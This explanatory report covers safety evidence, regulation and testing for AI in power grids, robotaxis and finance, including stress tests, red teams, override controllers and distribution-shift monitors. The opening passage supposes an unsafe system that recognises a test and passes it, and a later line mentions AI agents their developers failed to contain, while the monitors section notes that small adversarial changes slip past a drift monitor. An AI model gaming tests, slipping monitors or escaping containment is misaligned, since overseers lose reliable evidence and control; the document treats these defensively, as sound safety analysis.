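Suppose a safe system would pass a test 95% of the time and an unsafe one 50% of the time. A pass is then 1.9 times as likely if the system is safe, which is modest evidence of safety. If an unsafe system can recognise the test and also passes 95% of the time, the ratio falls to 1 and a pass is no evidence of safety. Comparing these probabilities shows how a recognisable test loses its value as evidence, but someone still has to estimate how often an unsafe system would pass.

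### Keeping a safety case up to date

The National Academies committee concluded that some assumptions about machine learning cannot be checked before deployment. For example, engineers can test whether a model notices unfamiliar objects, but only with unfamiliar objects they have thought of. The committee also found that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, partly because training tends to sacrifice performance in rare cases to improve it in common ones. A safety case therefore needs updating as people learn how the system behaves in service.

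Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a way to do this with data from the field. Like the cell method, theirs divides operating conditions into situations, such as fog at dawn. For each situation it estimates the success rate as

(successes + 1) / (trials + 2).

The added numbers keep the estimate near 50% until there is enough data to move it. The method also records an uncertainty of 2 / (trials + 2), so engineers can tell a poor result from a lack of evidence. If sensors cannot identify a car's situation, the method divides a failure among the possible situations, for example by assigning 0.8 of it to fog and 0.2 to clear weather.

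Herd and colleagues tried this on a model that detects people in driving photographs. Overall, it found 16,101 of 24,650 people, or 65%. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found only 5 of 22, and its estimated detection rate was 25%, with high uncertainty. Even if it had missed all 22, the overall figure would have rounded to 65%. The separate estimate gives an operator a reason to collect more data in fog or keep the cars off the road until it has.

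However, the number of situations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, many of which would have hardly any data. The method also gives old results the same weight as new ones. Suppose a detector fails 1% of the time in 10,000 trials, then an update raises its failure rate to 10%. After another 1,000 trials, the combined estimate would be only about 1.8%.

Herd and colleagues have applied CUBICS only to single components. They acknowledge that it cannot account for attacks or conditions missing from the list of situations. Like other fleet records, its counts could also hide a fault that all the cars share.

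## What regulators of grids, transport and finance require

A safety case can be voluntary, and engineering standards bind a company only when a law, permit or contract requires them. Regulators can demand evidence before a system enters service, limit its use, or take it out of service. But much of their published material on AI in infrastructure is voluntary guidance, and most binding rules cover one product or one firm at a time.

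| Measure | Legal force | Who it covers | Reach beyond one product or firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, from December 2027 for infrastructure | Mainly companies that supply AI systems | Little |
| International guidance on AI in industrial control | Voluntary | Infrastructure operators | Little |
| North American grid planning standard | Binding | Grid planners | The whole grid |
| North American alert on large computing sites | Binding duty to reply, voluntary actions | Grid companies | Many sites disconnecting together |
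| California's freeway restriction | Binding | Waymo | One company's fleet |
| US guidance on banks' models | Voluntary | Large banks | None |
| EU and UK rules on critical suppliers | Binding | Financial firms (EU) and designated suppliers (both) | Suppliers that many firms share |

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 is binding law. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

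The supplier of such a system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The system must also be accurate, robust and protected against attacks such as data poisoning. Meeting these requirements takes much broader evidence than a failure rate, but suppliers of infrastructure systems will mostly assess that evidence themselves. According to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), biometric systems are the only stand-alone uses on the Act's high-risk list that can require an outside assessor.

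The Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, entered into force on July 27, 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It postponed the duties for infrastructure systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that already need EU safety approval, such as lifts, the new date is August 2, 2028.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the duties unless their designs change significantly after it, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private utility could therefore buy a load forecaster in November 2027 and use it for years without its supplier ever having to comply. The amended article does not specify whether retraining a model counts as a significant design change.

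It is also uncertain whether a load forecaster is a safety component. Under the amended definition, a system qualifies if its supplier intends it to reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used only to optimise performance does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier could market a forecaster as a way to save fuel and argue that the utility's spare capacity covers any error, which would be true on most days but perhaps not on the coldest. The definition also concerns the failure of a single component, so a supplier has little reason to consider what would happen if ten utilities used the same forecaster.

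Suppliers will have to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health or property, and "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. The word "irreversible" could exclude many cascading failures. Spain restored power within 16 hours of the 2025 blackout, so if AI caused a similar failure, the supplier might have to report it only because of the harm to people or property.

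The EU AI Act mostly leaves cars, trains and aircraft to their own safety laws, so it does little to regulate robotaxis. In finance, it treats credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, but not fraud detection or trading.

### Guidance for infrastructure operators

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in Australia and several other countries published principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The principles advise operators to learn how AI can fail, use it only where the benefits justify the risks, test it before relying on it, keep people in charge, and have a safer mode to fall back on. They strongly advise against letting large language models make safety decisions. Operators should ask suppliers whether a product contains AI, since they could otherwise install it without knowing.

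The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary framework for managing AI risks and has been working on a profile, or adapted version, for critical infrastructure, which would also be voluntary.

This guidance is voluntary, but it can gain legal force if a utility writes it into a purchase contract or a regulator makes it a condition of approval. The New York order of September 2026 is binding, but it requires utilities only to list the AI they use, not to show that it is safe.

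### Grid planning and the NERC alert

Grid companies already face binding rules about the system as a whole. In the United States, NERC's reliability standards become enforceable, with fines, once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The main planning standard, TPL-001, requires planners to assess every year, mainly through simulations, whether the grid could withstand the loss of lines, generators and other equipment. The standard applies whatever causes the loss, whether a lightning strike or a faulty learned model.

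However, the standard has a gap that matters for data centres. For most single faults, planners must show that the grid would not have to cut off customers beyond those connected to the faulty equipment, but this limit excludes demand that customers' own equipment disconnects. A simulation of the July 2024 fault in northern Virginia could therefore show a loss of about 1,500 MW of data centre demand and still meet the standard, provided that voltage and frequency stayed within their limits.

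In its alert of May 2026, NERC asked planners to fill this gap by looking for faults that would make many computing sites disconnect together, and to add those faults to the cases they study if the combined loss would break planning limits. NERC also recommended direct lines of communication between grid operators and computing sites, so operators can give instructions in an emergency.

The alert went to six kinds of grid company, including planners and transmission owners. They had to acknowledge it by May 11 and answer 33 questions by August 3, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers From Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) states that companies "must implement" the alert's seven actions, but under the alert's own text they are not required to and face no penalty if they don't.

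Data centre owners have no duties under the alert, so a grid company that needs a site's protection settings has to ask for them or require them as a condition of connection. NERC therefore wants large sites to register with it and follow binding standards. The proposed threshold is 20 MW of connected demand at a single high-voltage connection point, including at least 1 MW of computing (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers*, 2026). NERC aimed to put the first standard to its board in December 2026, after which FERC would have to approve it.

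A per-site threshold can miss a risk that comes from many sites together. Eighty sites of 19 MW could drop about as much demand as was lost in the July 2024 event, and none would have to register. The proposal would still cover much of the risk, because many new data centres are far larger than 20 MW.

### Robotaxi restrictions in California and China

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. The DMV said such incursions kept recurring despite earlier corrective steps. On Highway 280, a Waymo car had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. The DMV's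 stated grounds did not include the mass stoppages in San Francisco. Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

The DMV publicly justified the restriction by citing a few incidents, without giving a failure rate. This is reasonable when cars share software. If three cars make the same mistake at one closure, that is good evidence that the rest of the fleet could make it too, even though it is weak evidence of how often the mistake happens.

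The order applies only in California, but Waymo paused freeway rides in all its markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reported that the restriction will last until the company corrects the problems. Showing that it has done so may take a while, because by the zero-failure bound, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a mistake to support a claim that its cars wrongly enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 closures. The restriction also covers Waymo's permit for driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), so the company cannot collect this evidence on the state's freeways without a person at the wheel.

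Another California law deals more directly with stopped fleets. Since July 2026, it has let emergency officials tell a robotaxi company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. Legislators passed the law in 2024, before the San Francisco blackout. It might have kept more cars from entering the blacked-out streets, but it would have helped less with those already stuck behind other cars. It would also do little if the cars lost their connection, as those in Wuhan may have.

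The United States had no federal safety law for autonomous vehicles as of May 2026, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). Federal regulators can still require crash reports and order recalls under general vehicle safety law.

China reportedly went further than California. Gioino, citing Bloomberg, wrote that a few weeks after the Wuhan stoppage, Beijing suspended new permits nationwide. No robotaxi company, even those with no connection to Wuhan, could enlarge its fleet, start new tests or expand to more cities. The measure was blunt and did nothing about cars already in service elsewhere, but it limited the number of cars that could stop together, which checking one company's software would not do.

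### Bank models and trading algorithms

In April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies, mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends that a bank examine a model's design and assumptions, compare its outputs with what happened, and monitor it in use. Experts who are independent enough to be objective should challenge the model. These principles also apply to models from outside suppliers, even those whose code is secret.

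The guidance is not enforceable in itself. A bank will not face supervisory criticism just for departing from it, but regulators can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. The guidance covers ordinary machine learning but excludes generative AI and agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". They plan to ask the industry for information about both, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

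The guidance addresses common causes of failure within a bank by recommending that the bank consider the risk from all its models together, including shared data, assumptions and methods. But in the earlier example of 40 funds that sell together, 40 separate firms use the same model. Even if all of them were banks and followed the guidance perfectly, none would have to find out what the others were using.

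Trading rules are stricter, and some apply to the whole market. In the European Union, investment firms must test their trading algorithms and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. American exchanges pause share trading across the market if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. The pause can interrupt a wave of selling whether or not AI caused it, but only after a large fall in prices.

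### Shared suppliers in finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies since January 2025. These companies must test their systems, plan how they would leave an important technology supplier, and assess whether they depend on it too heavily. The most important firms must also hire testers to carry out realistic simulated attacks, usually every three years.

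DORA also requires each firm to keep a register of its technology contracts. European authorities combine these registers to find the suppliers whose failure would do the most harm, and in November 2025 they designated 19 as critical. The authorities can inspect these suppliers and penalise them for withholding information. Their recommendations are not binding, but national regulators can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend their use of a supplier that has not addressed a serious risk.

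In Britain, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical. Under binding rules in force since January 2025, a designated supplier must report major incidents and test whether it could keep its services running through severe disruption. The Treasury had not designated any suppliers when Parliament's Treasury Committee examined AI in finance in January 2026, so the rules did not yet apply to any of them.

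Both regimes cover technology services in general, so they could apply to an AI developer if enough financial firms relied on it. They are better suited to outages than to shared errors. If a cloud service stops, hundreds of banks notice within minutes. But a credit model that underestimates the same risk at every bank could pass an availability test because it keeps running.

### The dispute over new AI duties

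Pendleton and colleagues argue that few guardrails exist for AI's most serious risks, and address their recommendations to federal and state governments, companies and other organisations. They think investment in AI is now strong enough to pay for resilience measures, but that this opportunity will not last.

The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, published 18 recommendations in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* after roundtables with nearly 70 participants. It wants US policy to make the ability to keep operating through attacks a central aim. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue that AI designed for statistical uncertainty copes badly with cascading failures, and propose limits on how much it can do by itself. In *The Invisible Backbone*, Americans for Responsible Innovation calls for the government to recognise the AI sector itself as critical infrastructure.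 This would mainly improve planning and information sharing, so it is a smaller step than new safety duties.

Bob Kolasky, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, told CyberScoop that he expects companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to receive that designation eventually. The US government's ANCHOR-CI programme, introduced in July 2026, already lets CISA bring companies together quickly when a cyber threat emerges. Kolasky thought it was still unclear whether the programme would work better than the arrangements the government had scrapped the year before.

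Some doubt that "critical infrastructure" is a good basis for AI rules. *Critical Risks* (Mittelsteadt 2024), a Mercatus Center brief, described AI safety in infrastructure as one of the "lowest common denominators" of debate in Washington, and called for rethinking infrastructure policy so that AI regulation could be better targeted. One problem is that the category includes both a model that controls a substation and one that sorts a water company's emails, and identical duties for both would waste effort on the second. Sledjeski's *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* offers a way to set priorities if Congress decides to regulate.

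Existing sector rules also have advantages. Their regulators know the equipment, and a rule such as the N-1 criterion protects customers whatever causes a failure. Adding a second set of rules can mean more paperwork without more safety. European lawmakers partly accepted this argument in the Omnibus, where they attributed a heavier-than-expected burden to late standards and unprepared authorities. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where product safety laws already give equal protection, so that suppliers can skip the overlapping duties.

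Delay can also lead to deaths if the new technology is safer than the old. By Waymo's figures, its cars have about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would. At 12 million miles a month, halting the whole service for a month could lead to about 37 more injury crashes if people drove the same distance instead. If they drove only half as far, because so many robotaxi miles are driven without passengers, the figure would be about 14. These estimates exclude freeways, so they do not cover the effects of the November restriction. They also exclude harm from blocked streets.

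There is a strong case for relying on sector rules where they already limit what can happen to the whole system, but a weak one where nobody is responsible for the combined effect. For example, data centre owners had no duty to stay connected through a voltage dip, and bank guidance does not cover the AI agents that firms are starting to use. Companies are unlikely to fill such gaps on their own, because much of the harm falls on other people.

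Some gaps can be closed without a law specific to AI. A rule on data centres' electrical protection, for example, would apply whether the centres trained AI or stored photographs. Duties specific to AI make more sense for problems that learned models create or make worse, such as poisoned training data or an update that changes a model's behaviour in rare conditions.

Regulators could require operators to report which models they use and who supplies them, which would be a light burden. New York's utilities did not have to stop using any system while they made their lists. If the lists name suppliers and versions, the state could find out that two neighbouring utilities rely on the same forecasting model, which the utilities themselves may not know. European financial authorities already use DORA's registers to find shared technology suppliers.

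## Tests and designs aimed at rare, coordinated failures

A register of shared models can tell regulators which operators might fail together, but not how much harm that would do. To find out, engineers and regulators can search deliberately for rare, damaging events. They can also design systems so that a failure does limited harm, however likely it is. The main search methods differ in what they need and in which failures they can find:

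| Method | Input | Output | Failures it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | A simulator and the operational profile | A failure probability | Common-cause and cascading |
| Adaptive stress testing | A simulator and the probability of each disturbance | Likely routes to failure | Common-cause and cascading, some strategic |
| Combination search | A model of the grid | Sets of outages that cause blackouts | Cascading, and strategic if it looks for the worst case |
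| System-wide stress test | A scenario and firms' planned responses | The combined effect on markets | Common-cause and cascading |
| Red-team exercise | Live systems and intelligence about attackers | Working routes of attack | Strategic |

For the simulation methods, the last column depends on what the simulator contains. A simulator with only one self-driving car in it cannot show a fleet failing together.

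### Importance sampling

The simplest way to estimate the probability of a rare failure is to simulate ordinary conditions many times and count the failures. With n runs and a true failure probability p, the typical relative error is about 1/√(np). An error of 10% requires np = 100, or about 100 observed failures. If p is one in a million, that takes 100 million runs.

Importance sampling needs far fewer runs because it makes dangerous conditions common in the test and then corrects for having done so. The engineer draws inputs from a test distribution T instead of the operational profile Q, and gives each failure a weight:

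p ≈ (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) · Q(xᵢ)/T(xᵢ),

where f(x) is 1 if the system fails on input x. If an input is 1,000 times as common in the test as in use, a failure on it counts for a thousandth as much.

Suppose a car crashes only when one vehicle cuts in sharply while another brakes. That situation arises on 1 trip in 100,000, and the car crashes on 10% of those trips, so the crash probability p is one in a million. The engineer makes the situation occur in half of all runs, which gives each crash a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. In 1,900 runs the car crashes about 95 times, so the estimate of p is 95 × 0.00002 / 1,900, or one in a million. The typical error is 10% of p, the same as for 100 million ordinary runs.

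The method can miss weaknesses that the engineer did not think of. Suppose the car always crashes in a second situation that is just as rare, which raises its true failure probability to 11 in a million. The 1,900 runs have only about a 1% chance of including that situation. An engineer who runs the test once, as most do, will almost certainly report one in a million, with an apparent error of 10%. Statisticians still call the method unbiased because the errors cancel out over many repetitions. In the rare test that includes the second situation, the estimate jumps to about 1 in 1,000, which offsets the low estimates from the other tests.

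Choosing T by hand is impractical for real traffic, which has too many variables. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to choose it. The simulated vehicles around the tested car mostly drive as people do in recorded traffic, but at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous move, with a probability that the network sets. Since most moments of driving contain no information about crashes, the researchers discarded more than 99% of the time steps and trained the network only on the critical ones.

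They then compared how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%:

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Learned traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
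| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the tracks, a real car responded to virtual traffic. The simulation results are better supported than the track results, because 234 million simulated trips in ordinary traffic gave matching crash rates. Nobody could drive 25 million trips on a track, so the larger speed-ups rest on a calculated comparison. When the network learned from traffic it was generating itself, the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate.

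A network trained against one car may also focus on the wrong moves when it tests another. Feng and colleagues tested a second simulated car without retraining the network and still got a speed-up of about 1,000 times. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies the same kind of learning to adaptive test environments.

A larger limit is that a simulator can produce only the failures its makers allowed for. Feng and colleagues cite a scheme that describes driving in six layers, but they modelled mainly two, road geometry and moving objects. They left out weather, temporary changes such as roadworks, and digital information. Their simulator could not have produced the San Francisco stoppage, because it did not model dark traffic signals or a queue for remote assistance.

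An engineer could add both, and importance sampling could then estimate how often a fleet would jam. Importance sampling would still not help against strategic failures, because its weights depend on how often each input occurs in normal use, and an attacker can make a one-in-a-billion input occur every day.

### Adaptive stress testing

Engineers often want to see a failure so that they can fix it, and care less about its exact probability. Adaptive stress testing searches a simulator for the most likely way to make a system fail. Researchers developed it for aircraft collision-avoidance software, and Koren and colleagues applied it to self-driving cars in 2018.

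At each step of a simulation, a search program chooses a disturbance, such as a sensor error or a pedestrian changing direction. The program earns a large reward if the system fails, but it is penalized for each unlikely disturbance, based on the logarithm of its probability. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely sequence of disturbances that causes a failure scores best. For example, a failure that needs one sensor error with a probability of 1 in 1,000 scores better than one that needs three changes of direction with a probability of 1 in 20 each, or 1 in 8,000 together.

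The search can be enormous. In a related experiment, Feng and colleagues let a program control the eight vehicles nearest to the tested car. Each could choose one of 33 moves every tenth of a second, which gives about 1.4 trillion combinations per step. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress, but a version trained only on critical moments learned to cause crashes, including one in which three vehicles boxed the car in.

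This experiment rewarded any crash and did not penalize unlikely moves. Real drivers seldom cooperate to surround someone, so that crash is poor evidence about everyday safety. It is more relevant to strategic failures, because an attacker who hijacked several cars could coordinate them.

Such a search can also reveal a common cause of many failures. Cho and Behl (2020), in *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning*, found that their program learned to add dense fog, which disabled a simulated car's perception and stopped it mid-drive. Fog would reach every car in the district at once. The test included only one car, so an engineer who recorded the result as a single failure would have missed the more important danger that many cars could stop together.

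The method finds examples of failures but does not estimate the probability of failure. If it finds none, the system may be safe, or the search may have got stuck.

### Searching for combinations of grid outages

The N-1 criterion covers single losses, and a large grid has too many possible combinations of three outages to simulate. "Random chemistry", a method that Eppstein and Hines published in 2012, finds dangerous combinations without checking them all. It starts with a large random set of outages, say 80 lines, that causes a blackout in a simulation. It then tries random halves of the set until it finds one that still causes a blackout, and repeats this with the smaller set. Finally, it removes outages from the set one at a time until every remaining outage is necessary for the blackout.

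If three particular lines cause the blackout, a random half of the 80 lines contains all of them about 12% of the time, so the first halving takes about eight tries. Getting from 80 lines to the critical three takes roughly 45 simulations. Each search finds only one dangerous set, so engineers repeat it many times from different starting points. In 2015, Rezaei, Hines and Eppstein combined the results of such searches with the probability of each outage. On two test grids, this method estimated the risk of large blackouts at least 100 times faster than random sampling.

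Another kind of search looks for the worst case. Salmeron, Wood and Baldick described one in 2004 for planning against terrorism. An attacker disables a set S of at most k elements, the operator makes the best response a, and L is the demand that customers lose. The search solves

max over S of [ min over a of L(S, a) ].

It needs no estimate of how likely an attack is, which makes it suitable for strategic failures. But it assumes the operator knows what has happened and responds perfectly, whereas the Ohio operators in 2003 did not know they were losing lines.

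Both searches can also miss blackouts that the grid model leaves out. If the model keeps data centres connected during a voltage dip, as planners' studies did before the Virginia events, no search will find a combination that disconnects them.

### System-wide stress tests

A stress test assesses how a system copes with one chosen severe scenario, whatever its probability. Financial regulators have usually tested one firm or one sector at a time, which can hide conflicts between firms' plans. Suppose ten funds each plan to borrow £1 billion from the same bank in a crisis, but the bank will lend only £3 billion in total. Each fund passes its own test, but together they are £7 billion short and have to sell assets instead. In the earlier example, £2 billion of sales lowered the price by 1%, so selling £7 billion would lower it by a further 3.5%.

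The Bank of England (2024) looked for such conflicts in what it described as the first exercise of its kind in the world. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes and hedge funds. Together they accounted for over 60% of trading in UK government bonds. In the two-week scenario, a geopolitical shock hit markets faster and more widely than any recent crisis, and a hedge fund defaulted. The firms reported how they would respond, and the Bank used several rounds of discussion to explore how one firm's actions would affect the others.

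Their combined actions made the shock worse. Many funds expected to raise cash through repo, a form of short-term borrowing secured on bonds. The banks had the capacity to lend more, but said they generally would not at the start of the crisis, and some would not renew existing loans. A test of either group alone would probably have missed this mismatch, because each group's plan made sense by itself.

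The government bond market held up, although further sales would quickly have exhausted the banks' willingness to buy. The corporate bond market did much worse and suddenly ran short of buyers. Some of the selling came from pension schemes that needed cash for liability-driven investment funds, which help them match their assets to future pension payments. The funds wanted to restore their safety margins above the regulatory minimum, so a buffer meant to protect the pension sector added to the pressure on corporate bonds.

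The exercise covered both cascades and common causes, since one shock hit every firm. It tested only one scenario, and the Bank cautioned that different starting positions or a different shock would have changed the outcome. It also relied on what people said they would do, and a manager may be calmer in an exercise than in a real crisis. Firms also have some reason to describe their plans favourably to their regulator.

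### Have regulators stress-tested AI?

Parliament's Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests in January 2026, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026). In her April reply, Breeden agreed that stress tests were valuable and said the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational testing, but she did not announce a dedicated market test.

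By early December 2026, the Bank of England had still not run a market-wide stress test of AI trading. AI was one option for its next system-wide exercise, but the Bank had not decided, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The current exercise, on private markets, includes a fall in the value of AI companies. That tests the effect of investors losing faith in AI, not the danger of trading agents all selling together.

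Operational tests are further along. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will include a scenario involving the most advanced AI in its 2027 test of how firms withstand cyberattacks and restore services. The Bank also scheduled an exercise for December 2026 on how the authorities would coordinate during several simultaneous AI-related incidents. In October, an industry group had simulated disruption at a global cloud provider, which tested a common cause of failure but was not specific to AI.

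Firms' preparation is uneven. More than nine in ten banking executives told KPMG (2026) that their bank could withstand a large AI disruption, yet around half had run only one scenario test and more than a quarter had run none. That is a wide gap between confidence and testing, although KPMG advises banks on such matters and has an interest in finding them unprepared.

### Red teams on live systems

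In a red-team exercise, hired specialists attack an organisation as a real attacker would. The Bank of England's CBEST framework for these exercises dates from 2014, and the European Central Bank published a similar one, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Both begin with intelligence about who might attack the firm and how. The testers then try to reach the firm's critical functions on live systems, while only a few staff know about the exercise. Afterwards the firm gets a list of the routes that worked and a plan for closing them. According to Business Quarter, the Bank is updating CBEST because attackers' abilities are changing.

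A successful attack proves that a route exists, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that there is none. Suppose a firm has a serious weakness that a skilled attacker has a 5% chance of finding each week. A red team that works for 12 weeks, the minimum under the EU's rules for these tests, has a 46% chance of finding it. An attacker who keeps trying for a year has a 93% chance. An assessor who initially saw an even chance of such a weakness should lower that estimate only to about 35% after a 12-week test that finds nothing.

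Testers also have to avoid doing real damage, so they stop before the point where an attacker would cause it. They usually test one firm, and may never see how an attack on a shared supplier would affect the rest of the market. The same few companies run red-team tests for many banks, and may overlook the same weakness at all of them. AI agents could make longer and more varied exercises affordable, but an operator would have to contain the agents better than the developers did in the incidents of July 2026.

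### Simple overrides and monitors

All these searches can miss failures. An operator can also limit the harm from undiscovered failures without knowing how likely they are.

One approach is to let a learned controller run the system while a simple one can override it. Engineers verify only the simple controller and the rule for switching to it. The rule lets the learned controller act as long as the simple one could still keep the system safe afterwards. For example, a car with speed v = 20 m/s and braking deceleration b = 5 m/s² needs v²/2b = 40 metres to stop. The rule might check the distance ahead every tenth of a second, during which the car travels 2 metres. The override therefore has to brake if a check finds a stationary obstacle within about 42 metres, whatever the learned controller outputs.

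This is much easier than verifying the learned model. The National Academies committee found in 2025 that methods for proving properties of neural networks worked only on networks orders of magnitude smaller than current vision models, and that extending them to large language models was not feasible. Most of the proofs also covered small changes to an image, but bad weather changes images in ways that are hard to specify.

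The best practical evidence comes from American F-16 fighters, which since 2014 have carried a system that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot. It has saved more than ten pilots. The system overrides people, but the same principle applies to overriding a learned model.

An override can fail together with the model it guards if both use the same sensor. If a camera misses a stopped lorry, a distance check that relies on that camera will pass. An override that works as intended can also stop a whole fleet in the road if the same condition triggers it in every car.

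Monitors for distribution shift try to detect when a model is working outside the conditions it learned from. One such monitor, SafeML, compares incoming data with the training data. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) used it in a simulated convoy whose vehicles read speed-limit signs. The monitor measures the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change needed to make one set of values match another. If glare brightened every pixel by 30 units, the distance would be 30. The monitor then estimates the probability that chance alone would produce a distance that large. If that probability is below 1% for the red, green or blue channel of the image, the vehicle stops relying on the sign and switches to a simpler form of cruise control.

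If each of the three checks has a 1% false-alarm rate, between 1% and 3% of ordinary images would cause a false alarm, so a vehicle that read 100 signs daily would fall back unnecessarily one to three times a day. A simulated convoy also cannot show how often the monitor would catch changes on real roads.

These monitors are better suited to bad weather than to attackers. In the earlier adversarial picture example, the attacker shifted each pixel by 0.01, which can move the Wasserstein distance by at most 0.01. The model's answer changes, but the monitor would probably not flag the picture. Monitors can also cause a shared failure by correctly raising alarms at the same time. A snowstorm could make every car in a city switch to its fallback in the same minute, and a load forecaster's monitor is most likely to reject the forecast on the coldest night of the year, when operators need it most.

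### Limited authority and staged updates

A system can do less damage if it has less power to act. Thapa and colleagues propose a framework called "bounded deployment", in which the operator restricts what an AI system can access, isolates it from other systems, requires human approval for important actions and keeps a way to undo them. They do not measure how well it works.

In August 2012, a faulty software installation at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and cost the company more than $460 million. US regulators found that it lacked adequate controls to block orders beyond its financial limits. A hard cap would have reduced the loss even if no one had predicted the fault.

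Limits set separately for each agent can still allow a large combined failure. If a utility lets each of 1,000 agents switch off 2 MW of demand, no single agent can do much harm, but a shared error could remove 2,000 MW at once. Human approval can also fail in an emergency, when every agent asks the same few people for permission.

Staged updates limit how many machines receive a fault before somebody notices it. An operator installs a new version on perhaps 1% of its machines, waits, and then installs it on more. If CrowdStrike had done this in July 2024 and stopped after the first stage, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

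That fault was easy to catch because it crashed machines immediately. If a fault affects 1 machine in 10,000 each day, a trial on 1,000 machines has about a 10% chance of showing it on the first day and a 63% chance within ten days. Faults that appear only under certain conditions are harder to catch. A forecasting model that a utility retrains in June could pass every stage by August and still fail everywhere on the first freezing night. Staging therefore protects well against faults that appear quickly, but poorly against those that depend on rare conditions or on an attacker's timing.

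### Diverse suppliers, trading halts and manual operation

If half of all banks use one cloud provider and half use another, an outage at either stops half the banks instead of all of them. When many companies share a provider, one outage can stop them all. In October 2025 an outage at Amazon's cloud service took several companies offline, including Lloyds Banking Group, according to Claims Journal's *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount* (2026). Two suppliers can still fail together if both build on the same base model or rent the same data centre. They can also fail in sequence if the first supplier's customers all switch to the second and overload it.

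Trading halts interrupt a cascade by giving people time to look for real buyers. In the Flash Crash, prices recovered after a five-second pause. American exchanges halted the whole stock market four times in March 2020. An industry working group later concluded that the halts had worked as intended, although nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without them.

China fared much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market twice in its first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening. Regulators then suspended the rule. Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it begins, which can speed up the fall. Programs that all factor in the same threshold could react this way faster than people.

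If markets adopted the "kill switch" that Breeden suggested studying and it stopped only AI agents, someone would have to work out which orders came from AI. The switch could also remove the agents that were buying. A halt based on prices would not require identifying AI orders.

Manual operation is the last resort when operators cannot trust their automated systems. After hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, the utilities sent crews to substations to close circuit breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. This worked because the equipment still had manual controls and the crews knew how to use them.

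It is also limited by the number of trained people. If ten crews each need an hour per substation, they can restore 30 substations in three hours, but 300 would take 30 hours. A fault in software that many utilities share would leave them all short of crews on the same day, so few could lend crews to their neighbours.
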